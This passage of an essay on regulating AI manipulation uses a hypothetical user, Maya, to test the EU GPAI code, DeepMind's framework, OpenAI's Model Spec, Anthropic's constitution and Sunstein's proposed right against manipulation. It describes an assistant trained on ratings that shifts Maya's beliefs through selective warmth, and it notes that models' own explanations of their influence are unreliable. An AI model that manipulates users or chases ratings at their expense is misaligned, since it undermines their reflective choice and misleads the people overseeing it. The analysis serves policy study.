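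The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines the risk as enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", either across whole populations or among people who take high-stakes decisions. It mentions multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Because the definition covers beliefs as well as behaviour, an assessor wouldn't have to find a harmful decision. But the word "strategic" suggests a propaganda campaign. Maya isn't a high-stakes decision-maker in the intended sense, and her assistant has no common message for its millions of users. The developer could argue that the definition excludes an unplanned habit that pushes people in different directions. An assessor could answer that the code also lists a model's own tendency to manipulate, and the number of people who use it, as sources of risk.

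The rules on testing are more useful here than the definition. Companies that sign must test a model in conditions that match its expected use, which for Maya's assistant should mean several evenings of personal conversation rather than a list of single questions. They must also let qualified outside evaluators test it, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The evaluators should get enough time, typically at least 20 working days, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Twenty working days is enough for four evenings of conversation and a rating a week later, but not for a study of lasting changes in people's standards.

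An enforcer would need the company's risk assessment and the evaluators' results and test methods. However, the EU stated in its 2026 amendment that codes of this kind have limited legal effect, and a company that follows one isn't presumed to have complied with the law.

### What AI companies promise

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and so could reasonably be expected to cause extra harm on a severe scale. Experiments such as those of Akbulut and colleagues with Gemini 3 Pro are the right sort of evidence for judging whether a model has reached this level.

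The level is based on what a model could do, mainly when someone misuses it. Maya's assistant could soothe people out of their worries every evening and remain far below the level, which a much more persuasive model could exceed without ever manipulating anyone. To apply this rule to her developer, an assessor would need to measure how much the assistant can influence people when someone tries to make it do so, and would learn little about what it did to Maya.

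OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents about how their models should behave in ordinary conversations. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited the assistant from steering users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", such as by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under this version, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of what they value.

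The older wording fits the adviser who hid the lost customer better than it fits Maya's assistant, which has no goal of making her stay or go. To apply that wording to the assistant, one would have to argue that seeking a high rating counts as an agenda. The emphasis on human agency suits her case better, but serving her values doesn't protect her once the assistant has changed them. An assessor would have to ask whether the assistant served the intentions she had on the first evening.

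Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude focuses on how Claude influences people. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or "bypass someone's rational agency", and may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Anthropic also wants Claude to help people think better "by their own lights".

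By this standard, the assistant wronged Maya even if she never comes to harm, because the warmth of its replies depended on which feelings she mentioned, not on whether her worries were justified. The word "bypass" is less helpful, since manipulation often works through a person's reasoning. And "by their own lights" raises the old problem of whether to go by Maya's earlier judgment or her later one.

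Outsiders can check some of this by reading the documents and trying the matched conversations described earlier on the assistant. Asking the assistant to explain its influence is less reliable, as the experiment by Williams and colleagues showed. Outsiders can't see how the company scores replies in training, or whether anybody stops a release when the model breaks the rules. An assessor should use the version of the document that applied when Maya had her conversations, because companies revise these documents.

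### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

All of these rules leave Maya depending on a regulator or a company. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a right not to be manipulated. He describes manipulation as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice, much like the earlier working definition. He accepts that this is only approximate, because manipulation takes many forms, but thinks the law can deal with the clear cases without a formula that covers every one. He would start with the worst cases, such as tricks that take people's money or time without their real consent.

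This is a sensible way to make law. Courts have long applied ideas such as negligence and good faith without exact definitions, and settled borderline cases over time. It works best when mistakes are easy to correct. A court that ordered the developer to stop training on Maya's ratings, or to refund her subscription, could accept a vaguer definition than a regulator about to impose a €35 million fine.

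Maya's complaint would be simpler under such a right, because the wrong is how the assistant treated her, and she wouldn't have to prove that leaving her job was a mistake. She would need her transcripts, evidence that the assistant's replies followed a pattern across users, and proof that she had asked for help with thinking. The developer's records would show whether the pattern came from training on ratings. But hers is not one of the worst cases, and a court that began with hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions might take years to reach it. She would also have to want to sue, and she currently thinks she made a good decision.
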